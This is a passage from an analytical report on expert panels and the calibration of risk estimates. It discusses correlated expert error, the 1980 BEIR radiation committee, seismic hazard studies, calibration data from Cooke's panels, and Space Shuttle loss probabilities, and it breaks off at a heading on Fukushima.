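The Reactor Safety Study's medical advisers agreed unanimously that even their reduced cancer estimates were probably too high, but the 2006 estimate was about 13 times higher. A panel's agreement is good evidence only if its members had separate reasons for their answers and could have reached different ones.

### How panels come to agree

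Sometimes a panel agrees because of whom the organisers invited. Lewis and colleagues blamed the study's narrow range for cancers on a team that represented too few of the views current among specialists. Such a team can agree without anyone suppressing doubts, because the specialists who would have disagreed are not on it.

Members may also have learned the subject from the same data. For example, every radiation panel that relied on pre-1986 estimates of the bomb survivors' doses shared the same error, and comparing its members' answers would not have exposed it. Earthquake specialists face the same problem with models. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) warn in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that if only a few equations exist for predicting ground shaking in a region, agreement among them is no evidence that the uncertainty is low.

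A panel that has to produce a joint statement has a further reason to agree. Budnitz and colleagues point out that the statement may reflect negotiation and strong personalities more than shared belief. Discussion that focuses on points of agreement can also lead the panel to understate its uncertainty.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. If r is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they all miss by the same amount. The error of their average has variance

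σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten experts with r = 0.5, m is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at that correlation a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent experts.

| Correlation r | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
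|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Shared error also makes a panel look more accurate than it is. For example, ten experts might each estimate an accident rate and typically be wrong by a factor of 10. If their errors are independent, their answers scatter by about a factor of 10, but the average is typically wrong by only a factor of 2. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.9, their answers scatter by only a factor of 2, but the average is typically wrong by a factor of 9. An analyst who assumed the second group's errors were independent would estimate that its average was typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.3.

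The answers alone are not enough to estimate r, because an error that every expert shares does not add to the scatter. Estimating r also requires questions with known answers, or at least some knowledge of the data and methods the experts share.

### The radiation committee of 1980

The committee behind the 1980 BEIR report had to agree on a single position and couldn't. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked for the report in 1976 to help it set radiation limits. Edward Radford, the epidemiologist who chaired the committee, favoured the linear model. Harald Rossi, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, favoured a purely quadratic model, in which risk rises with the square of the dose. For a single dose of 10 rads, Rossi's model gave roughly a tenth of the risk that Radford's did.

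Their dispute became public at a press conference in May 1979, soon after the Three Mile Island accident. Knudson (1980), a reporter for the *Baltimore Sun*, describes how Radford presented the committee's findings and Rossi answered with a much lower minority estimate. Radford then challenged Rossi to a public debate. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, was in the audience. He decided that the Academy did not have a report, and it stopped distributing the document.

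Seven members of the committee rewrote the cancer section. Handler kept Radford and Rossi out of the group, hoping to end the polarisation. Albert Hilberg, the committee's staff scientist, told Knudson that the group was stuck between the linear and quadratic models until Jacob Fabrikant, who led the discussions, asked whether there was a middle ground. They settled on the linear-quadratic model, which contains both a linear and a quadratic term. This cut estimated cancer deaths to about half the 1979 figure.

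The model was partly a diplomatic compromise, but it also had a biological rationale. According to Handler's covering letter to the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), many members thought it fitted the data best. The committee used the linear model as an upper limit on risk and the quadratic model as a lower limit. Radford and Rossi both refused to endorse the result, and the Academy printed their opposing dissents.

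The published summary estimated that a single dose of 10 rads would raise cancer deaths by 0.5% to 1.4% of their natural number. This nearly threefold range reflected only different ways of projecting risk over a lifetime, all using the linear-quadratic curve. It left out the tenfold gap between Radford's model and Rossi's that the committee had been arguing about.

The wider span, from the quadratic to the linear model, showed the range of opinion. It was not an uncertainty range like a 90% range, because the committee gave no probability that the truth lay inside it. In his letter, Handler treated it more as a set of options. Regulators could use the linear figures if they wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if they wanted the scientists' best judgment. He defended the year's delay by saying that the first version might have created "the false impression of a clear consensus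 where none exists".

The report described the range of expert opinion more candidly than the Reactor Safety Study had, but its preferred estimate held up poorly. The 2006 figure for slow, low doses is far above the compromise model's range and slightly above even the linear model's highest value. Beyea (2012), in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*, reports that the survivors' data support a straight-line relation between dose and risk below 0.1 sievert, although some recent analyses find a curve. The Academy published both a range and a compromise estimate, although Handler had told Knudson that stating a range of uncertainty was far more valid than "splitting it down the middle".

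### Two panels, one set of earthquakes

Comparing separate panels can reveal uncertainty that neither panel shows alone. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey advised the NRC that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two groups then estimated the probability of various strengths of shaking at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, covered most of the same ones.

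The Livermore team questioned many experts individually, in separate exercises on where earthquakes start and how strongly the ground shakes. EPRI grouped its earth scientists into teams and questioned each team as a unit. For ground shaking, EPRI's own analysts weighted a set of models.

The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher. A National Research Council panel that later reviewed the episode put the gap at orders of magnitude. The medians were closer, because a mean over such a wide spread depends mostly on the largest values. Livermore's ranges were also much wider than EPRI's at sites where the panel compared them. A reader who had only the EPRI study could easily have taken its narrower ranges as a sign of better knowledge.

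Researchers at Livermore first traced the gap to the inputs. The two groups had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of ground shaking, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. As the National Research Council's panel observed, this explained the different answers but not why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. After further work, the Livermore researchers attributed the gap to how interviewers had elicited the experts' judgments. The laboratory questioned its experts again to improve their estimates of uncertainty, and *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) gives the new results. Once the researchers had accounted for the elicitation problem, the two groups' means differed only by small factors.

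The better agreement did not settle how large the hazard was. The NRC had been using 1 in 100,000 as its reference value for the median yearly chance of shaking stronger than a plant's design allowed for, based on 29 sites in the central and eastern United States. Preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 suggested that the figure for those sites had risen to about 1 in 15,000, mainly because of new models of ground shaking.

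In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up a seven-member committee to deal with the discrepancy. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had also served on the Lewis review. Some sponsors wanted the committee to work out which study was right. The committee concluded that such differences come mostly from procedure, not earth science, so it wrote guidance for future studies instead.

The committee's most useful idea was to distinguish between the things a panel can agree about. Experts can agree on a single value or on a probability distribution. Even if they disagree about both, they can agree on a distribution that represents the panel's views, or one that represents the views of the whole informed scientific community, which was the committee's goal. At its workshops on ground shaking, experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could have only one, but they gave remarkably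 similar weights to the whole set of models. A distribution that experts agree on in this way can still be very wide, because they may be agreeing that nobody knows the right value.

Agreement reached after discussion is still not independent confirmation. *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a later summary by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), explains that the discussions are meant to maximise the overlap between the experts' data, models and reasoning. They consider true independence unrealistic, so they try to make the experts equally dependent on one another, which is one condition for giving them equal weight. The greater overlap raises r in the formula above. Discussion may also make each expert more accurate, since everyone has seen the best evidence, but closer agreement afterwards doesn't show that it has.

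### One vote in five or one in a hundred

One expert can dominate a panel's mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the equally weighted mean is about 1 in 4,800.

Something similar happened in an earlier earthquake study, where one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Budnitz and colleagues call an expert an outlier only if their estimate is far from everyone else's and they can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives an outlier a fifth of the total weight.

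They argue for a smaller share because the panel is meant to represent the whole community of informed specialists, and a sample of five can easily over-represent a rare opinion. If even the outlier agrees that perhaps one specialist in a hundred would take the same view, the fair weight is 1/100. In the example above, this lowers the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000. The committee expected such cases to be rare and wanted the outlier to have every chance to argue that the view was more widely held.

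In practice, the rule applies mostly to high estimates, because an unusually low one barely affects a mean. If the fifth expert had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been about 1 in 125,000, close to what the other four believed. Budnitz and colleagues therefore reasonably think that reducing the weight of an expert whose estimate is low isn't worth the trouble. As a result, though, adjustments for outliers will nearly always lower the estimated risk.

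Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, object to the aim of this kind of weighting, which they call a "census" because it measures how common a view is among experts rather than how good it is. They would give more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The National Research Council's panel was unsure whether experts can assess what their whole community thinks.

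The radiation committee shows the danger of judging estimates by how many panel members support them. By August 1979 Handler believed that Rossi's side had become the majority. A count at that point would have favoured the lower estimates, but later evidence raised the estimates towards Radford's and then above them. Radford was not an outlier in Budnitz's sense, because he had data and reasons, but weighting views only by the number of members who held them would have ignored this.

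The objection seems right where experts can be tested on relevant questions. Where they can't, a census of their opinions is still useful for showing the range of views, as long as readers don't mistake it for a measured probability that any view is right.

### Two ways to average two ranges

The width of a panel's range also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. In the earlier example, the two experts whose ranges did not overlap gave estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, each with an error factor of 3.

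| | 90% range, per year | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 333 | 9 |
| Second expert | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 9 |
| Average of the endpoints | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 | 9 |
| Average of the distributions | 1 in 235,000 to 1 in 425 | about 550 |

The range in the third row runs from the geometric mean of the two lower ends to the geometric mean of the two upper ends. The geometric mean is the natural average for quantities that differ by large factors. This range is no wider than either expert's and overlaps with neither, so both experts would say that the true rate probably lies outside it. Ordinary averages of the endpoints also give a ninefold range, but one closer to the first expert's.

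For the last row, the analyst averages the two experts' probabilities that the true rate is below any given value. The bottom of the combined range is the value at which this average is 5%. The first expert gives almost no chance of a rate that low, so the second must give 10%. On the usual lognormal curve, that value is about 1 in 235,000. The same reasoning puts the top of the range at 1 in 425.

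If the two experts gave identical ranges, both methods would return that range. The methods give different results when the experts disagree, because averaging the endpoints discards the disagreement. Averaging the distributions can instead make the panel underconfident. If each expert's own 90% ranges already contain the truth 90% of the time, the combined range will usually contain it more often than that.

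An analyst can also look into why the experts differ. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts whose curves diverge because one relies on a piece of evidence that the other considers irrelevant. If the analyst concludes that the evidence probably has no bearing on very low values but can't be dismissed for moderate ones, the combined curve can follow the expert who considers it irrelevant at very low values and move towards the other expert at moderate ones. No fixed pair of weights would produce that curve. The analyst has to publish both original curves and the reasoning, so that others can check it. The National Research Council's panel thought that this kind of judgment may be at least as valid as a formula. The drawback is that the result depends on the analyst's opinion as well as the experts'.

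### When to leave someone out

A wider range does not always represent the uncertainty better. Suppose four well-informed engineers put a plant's accident rate at 1 in 10,000 a year with an error factor of 5. A fifth person, who knows almost nothing about the plant, gives the same central estimate with an error factor of 1,000. Nobody has learned anything new about the plant, but averaging the five distributions with equal weights raises the panel's error factor from 5 to about 18 and its range from 25-fold to more than 300-fold. If the distributions are lognormal, the mean rate rises from 1 in 6,200 to about 1 in 7 a year.

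The case for limiting a panel to the best-qualified people is that its range of estimates should reflect what informed specialists don't know, and an uninformed member's ignorance doesn't show that. Budnitz and colleagues therefore recommend formal nominations and written criteria, such as relevant training, peer-reviewed work and time to prepare. Members must also be willing to weigh every credible model instead of promoting their own. The organisers should agree in advance on the grounds for removing someone, including refusal to consider more than one theory.

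Such criteria can also screen out dissent. Experts with strong professional reputations may be more likely to hold mainstream views, and a person who insists on one theory may be either stubborn or right. Radford and Rossi might both have failed a test of willingness to compromise, yet without them the rewritten report would not have needed to show the extremes so plainly. It is safer to judge a view by its evidence and method, regardless of how far its conclusion is from everyone else's.

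Budnitz and colleagues advise the organisers of a first workshop on methods to keep adding experts until further ones would bring no substantially different method or interpretation. By that standard, ten experts who all use one model are too few, though five may be enough if they cover every serious approach between them. Budnitz and colleagues also advise organisers to choose a diverse group over a well-behaved one if they can't have both.

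## How often do experts' ranges contain the truth when it can be checked?

Experts' ranges usually contain the truth much less often than the experts expect. When researchers have checked 90% ranges against known answers, the ranges have typically contained the truth 30% to 60% of the time. A minority of experts are well calibrated, though, and some professional forecasters have been too cautious.

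### Egg production, an embankment and a pandemic

In early laboratory studies, people estimated quantities they were unlikely to know, such as total US egg production. Alpert and Raiffa, who published their results in 1982, asked for ranges wide enough that only 2% of the true values should fall outside them. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) tested experts in their own field by asking seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict the height at which a test embankment would make the clay beneath it fail. Each engineer also gave a range with a stated 50% chance of containing the answer.

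Newer studies have used the same approach. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024) tested whether different ways of thinking twice improve people's estimates. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, experts and members of the public answered four questions about the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Participants | Task | Confidence asked for | Ranges that contained the truth |
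|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa's participants | General knowledge | 98% | 57% |
| Seven geotechnical engineers | Failure height of one embankment | 50% | None |
| Participants in the 2024 laboratory study | Numerical estimates | 90% | 30% to 35% |
| 93 experts | Four COVID-19 forecasts | 75% | 46% |
| 1,459 laypeople | The same forecasts | 75% | 12% |

The engineers all judged the same embankment, so their seven misses are closer to one independent miss than to seven. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the four questions about one pandemic. Knowledge clearly helped on those questions, since the ranges of even laypeople who were good with numbers contained the truth only 17% of the time, but the experts' ranges still missed more than half the time.

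People who claim to be almost certain are also wrong more often than their stated odds imply. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a 1977 experiment in which people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Their confidence was about right at odds of up to 3 to 1. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time, which justifies odds of only 9 to 1.

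Officials whose work depends on judging uncertainty do no better on this kind of question. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Even when they gave a chance of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

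The officials had some knowledge, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But 68% of those scored would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The officials were about as overconfident as members of the public who took one of the surveys online.

These were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman presents them as a test of intuition. Judgments people make in their work can be calibrated quite differently. Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts and found systematic underconfidence. US intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation were considerably overconfident at first but later improved, according to a study of 199 of them.

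### Errors in measurements and projections

Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement, and later instruments show how large the error was. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old values of physical constants with much more precise later ones. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, extended such comparisons to the masses of particles, the lifetimes of excited nuclei and several other quantities. He expressed each error as

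x = (a − A) / Δ,

where A is the old value, Δ is its stated standard deviation and a is the later value. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, x would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of cases. Large errors were far more common than that, although Shlyakhter had dropped any above ten standard deviations to exclude most blunders.

To describe these long tails, he assumed that the real standard deviation is t times the stated one. The multiplier t is never below 1, and its excess over 1 follows half of a bell curve whose spread is u. If u is 0, the stated uncertainty is always right and the errors follow the normal curve. Averaging over all values of t gives a curve whose tail is approximately

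P(error exceeds x standard deviations) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)),

for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3. Shlyakhter found that u was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. Setting the formula equal to 5% shows how much wider a 95% range has to be.

| | Errors above 3 standard deviations | Errors above 5 standard deviations | Widening needed for a 95% range |
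|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.3% | 0.00006% | none |
| Measurements (u = 1) | 10% | 2% | × 2.0 |
| Projections (u = 3) | 33% | 16% | × 4.1 |

On these curves, a stated 95% range contains the truth about three quarters of the time for measurements and about half the time for projections.

The projections were United Nations population forecasts made in 1972 for 1985, and US government forecasts of energy production and use in 1990. The forecasters had published low and high values without attaching a probability to them. Shlyakhter treated the gap between these values as a 68% range, which was lenient, because assuming higher confidence would have made the forecasts look worse. The fourfold widening also excludes the largest errors. Shlyakhter left out 31 of 164 countries for extreme errors, such as those caused by unexpected migration, and more than a quarter of the energy sectors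 because their errors exceeded 100 standard deviations.

The experts' ranges did not become more reliable as their knowledge improved. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but the physicists also narrowed their ranges, so the errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainty. Similarly, the energy forecasts made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, and large misses were about as common.

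It is natural to widen an accident rate's range on a logarithmic scale, as Shlyakhter did for relative risks. This raises the error factor of a 90% range from 5 to about 19 at u = 1 and to more than 400 at u = 3. For a central estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the range at u = 1 runs from about 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 530. Neither value of u comes from reactor studies, so these figures only illustrate how much the range depends on the choice of u. Shlyakhter concedes that a standard factor ignores the quality of the particular study, and he advises analysts to state the factor separately so that readers can undo the widening.

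Ranges that are too narrow can also make something harmless look dangerous. Among 31 studies of leukaemia in workers exposed to electromagnetic fields, four found a statistically significant excess, when chance alone would produce about one. Shlyakhter pointed out that errors large enough to produce a false excess are about as common in physics. He didn't conclude that the fields were safe, because some errors in such studies can hide a real risk.

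### Panels that answer test questions

The most relevant evidence comes from experts working in their own fields. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his collaborators have collected results from panels whose members answer test questions with known answers alongside the questions of interest. Members usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. If an expert is calibrated, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains 90% of the true values, half of them on each side of the 50th percentile, with 5% below the range and 5% above it.

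The calibration score compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the shares observed over N questions, sᵢ, by calculating

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. An expert fails the usual test if that probability is below 5%. The test is fairly forgiving with ten questions. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only six of the ten answers still passes, with a score of about 10%, if the answers are spread evenly above and below the central estimates. An expert whose ranges contain only five scores at most about 1.4% and fails.

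Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of 530 experts failed a test of statistical accuracy. The experts sat on 49 panels and answered 580 test questions between them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, had earlier found that fewer than a third of the experts on 33 panels were statistically accurate. A failure doesn't always mean that an expert's ranges were too narrow, because experts whose central estimates are consistently too high or too low can also fail.

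Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, show where the true value fell relative to each expert's range in a 2018 panel on ice sheets. Twenty experts gave 90% ranges for 16 quantities, but only 54% to 60% of the ranges contained the truth, depending on how one treats values at the very edge. One expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and another's contained at most 4. On one question, only two of the twenty ranges clearly contained the answer, so the misses were far from independent.

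Luck alone does not explain why a minority of experts are well calibrated. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration score was higher than 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 panels, compared with the two or three expected if experts did not differ in skill. However, a dozen questions are too few to establish that an individual expert is well calibrated. In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (2022), the result was inconclusive for an expert whose 80% ranges contained the true value 75% of the time.

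Averaging the members' distributions helps a lot. Cooke and Goossens report that the equally weighted average failed the calibration test in only seven of the first 45 panels. But three of those failures were among seven panels that the European Union and the NRC set up to study the consequences of reactor accidents. In one of these, on how radioactive material moves through soil, all the experts did badly. A second look at the data found no explanation, and the organisers attributed the poor results to bad luck and to having only four experts on the panel.

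The collection has since grown to 107 panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 test questions each. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 10,189 forecasts from the 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten test questions. Whether a range contained the true value depended more on the expert than on the question. Agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026) adds that larger and more diverse panels are better calibrated when members give probability distributions. When they give single numbers, adding members makes the average worse, because a few enormous errors dominate it.

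### Why ranges come out too narrow

One proposed cause of overly narrow ranges is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number considered. Yudkowsky criticises the Reactor Safety Study on this point because it asked experts for a best value before asking for bounds. An expert who starts from the best value and moves outwards may stop too soon, at the first number that sounds implausible.

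The best-known evidence of anchoring is an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, and in later experiments warnings against anchoring had little or no effect.

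This shows that an irrelevant number can shift a single estimate. Showing that experts give narrower ranges when asked for the best value first would require comparing ranges given in both orders. The criticism therefore identifies a plausible flaw in the reactor study's procedure but does not measure how it affected the ranges.

Experts may also fail to imagine some of the ways they could be wrong. Shlyakhter suggests that analysts carefully work out the uncertainties they consider important and leave out those that seem negligible, but can miss much larger ones, such as a wrong model. His *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* describes measurements of uranium in the soil around a closed processing plant at Fernald, Ohio. A legal dispute led to a check of about 200 pairs of measurements on the same samples, and the errors had the same long tails as those in physics. An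 important reason was that the original work had overlooked the uncertainty in how much uranium the chemical process extracted from the soil.

Some of Friedman's results fit this explanation. He asked half of an audience for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People may find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false, but they may also tend to agree with whatever the question suggests.

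If lack of imagination were the main problem, prompting people to consider why they might be wrong should help. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* included such a prompt before a second estimate. The 90% ranges contained the true value no more than 35% of the time in any condition. That is evidence against a quick fix, but we can infer little from a short laboratory task about engineers who spend weeks looking for ways a system could fail.

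Experts may also narrow their ranges to be informative, though the evidence for this is thinner. Nobody learns much from a range of one accident in ten years to one in ten million, and an expert who offers it may seem not to know the subject. Cooke's panels do reward narrow ranges, but the scoring puts far more weight on calibration, so experts who want a good score have little reason to sacrifice calibration for narrowness. Most are poorly calibrated anyway, which suggests that narrow ranges do not depend on such a reward. Institutions can also encourage caution. Some scholars think that intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks, which would fit the underconfident Canadian forecasts.

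The width of experts' ranges does not by itself explain who fails on calibration. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel about office rents in Dutch cities in which the risk analyst with the narrowest ranges had a calibration score of 0.006%. The portfolio manager with the widest ranges also failed, with a score of 2%.

Lack of feedback is a somewhat better supported explanation for overconfidence. After Alpert and Raiffa scored their participants and explained the results, the share of answers outside the 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the intended 2%. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials took only one survey, so the study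 can't show whether the effect lasts.

The best record in Cooke's early collection belongs to nine experts who predicted the next morning's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange, and so learned the answer every day. Their averaged ranges had a calibration score of 95%, even though they could not predict the level better than a simple historical average. Feedback did not prevent overconfidence in the neutron measurements, where physicists could see past errors in print and still gave ranges that were too narrow. Frequent feedback on one's own forecasts may improve calibration more than occasional news about a predecessor's mistake.

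### From test questions to rare disasters

General-knowledge tests are weak evidence about the accuracy of engineers' risk estimates. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field. The panels therefore use test questions as close as possible to the ones the experts are asked to assess.

Sometimes the answers to a panel's real questions become known later, so those estimates can be checked too. The panel on Dutch office rents answered 16 test questions about published rent indices and estimated the rents of 15 properties, which the organisers learned a year later. The best expert's calibration score was 33% on the first 16 questions and 82% on all 31. The score of the equally weighted average fell from about 6% to 0.5%. Both good and poor calibration on the test questions carried over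 to the property rents, although the two sets of questions were very similar.

A panel on Dutch flood defences had a larger gap between its test questions and its real ones. The test questions compared predicted and measured water levels about 2 metres above the baseline, while the real questions concerned levels above 3.5 metres. Experts may judge a model's accuracy less well in extreme floods than in moderate ones, because water might behave in ways not found in the records. The gap between test questions and real ones is even larger for most disasters.

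How well skill carries over also depends on the subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time. The researchers also chose kinds of change with a frequency of at least 5% over 25 years. An accident with a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year has a probability of about 0.25% over the same period, one-twentieth of that minimum.

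Disaster panels have some advantages over people answering a survey, because they can study the problem for months, argue about it and submit their work to reviewers. But unlike stock-market forecasters, they hardly ever find out whether they were right. A rare disaster may also involve causes that the test questions didn't cover, so even a good record on those questions offers limited reassurance.

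The amount of widening matters most for the rarest outcomes. In one model of sea-level rise that Shlyakhter examined, the normal curve put the chance of the sea rising more than 150 centimetres by 2050 at about 1 in 190,000. Using the tail he had found for physical measurements raised the chance to 1.8%. He thought policy should be based on the second figure, but he had to use a tail from physics because there was no record of past errors in sea-level predictions.

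## Did the same thing happen with spacecraft, tsunamis and disease laboratories?

These cases only partly resemble the Reactor Safety Study. For the Space Shuttle, the Fukushima nuclear plant and a US animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, organisations used risk estimates that were far too low, according to later evidence or outside reviewers. But NASA's managers and the owner of the Fukushima plant also had much higher estimates from their own specialists. The 2012 Kansas assessment is closer to the Reactor Safety Study because its low figure came from the analysts' own assumptions.

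### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* loss. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of a fatal failure on each flight ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers.

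| Source of estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, same period | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA's limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's full assessment, 2009 | 1 in 85 (90% range: 1 in 123 to 1 in 59) |
| Later recalculation for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Later recalculation for *Challenger*'s last flight | 1 in 10 |
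| Flight record | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

The managers' figure conflicted with the record of similar rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for a mature rocket and doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

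NASA also overrode data in at least one formal study. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes an early assessment for a shuttle that was to launch a probe carrying plutonium. The analysts found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. These rates were about 25 to 250 times lower, and the Air Force noted that the reduction had no quantitative justification.

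The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from test data, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He assumed one more unforeseen failure in the next 250,000 seconds and 500 seconds of running per engine on each flight. That gave a 1 in 500 chance of failure per engine per flight, not counting known problems.

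The flight record is enough to reject the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about one in a million, compared with 39% at a rate of 1 in 100. But two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the rate was constant, a 90% range based on the record alone is about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of losing a shuttle at earlier points in the programme. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the accidents, by almost a factor of ten overall. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. A first version of Hamlin's study, quoted by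 the space history website collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the loss of *Challenger*. That was the only shuttle lost in those 25 flights. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had about a 27% chance of losing no more than one, so the record does not contradict the recalculation.

By this measure, the engineers' 1 in 100 was about ten times too low for the early flights, and the managers' estimate was 10,000 times too low. The recalculation benefits from hindsight, so it is a harsh standard for people working in 1985. Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents and estimated that a detailed assessment just before *Challenger* would have put the risk at about 1 in 50, a fifth of the recalculated figure.

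A factor of 5 is still large enough to put the recalculated risk outside a narrow range. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues gave a range with an error factor of only about 1.4. A range of that relative width around an estimate of 1 in 50 would run from 1 in 72 to 1 in 35, far from the recalculated risk. They noted that their own mean of 1 in 85 agreed well with the record at the time, which was two losses in 129 flights. The agreement is reassuring, but they had built the model after both accidents, and the record is far too short to test such a narrow range.

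After *Challenger*, the National Research Council urged NASA to use more quantitative methods, according to *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Better methods corrected the managers' error but did not uncover every danger. In 1998, before foam from the fuel tank destroyed *Columbia*, a limited assessment put the total risk at 1 in 234. NASA's 2006 model put the risk from debris strikes during ascent alone at 1 in 250, almost as high as the 1998 estimate for all risks combined.

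### Tsunami heights at Fukushima

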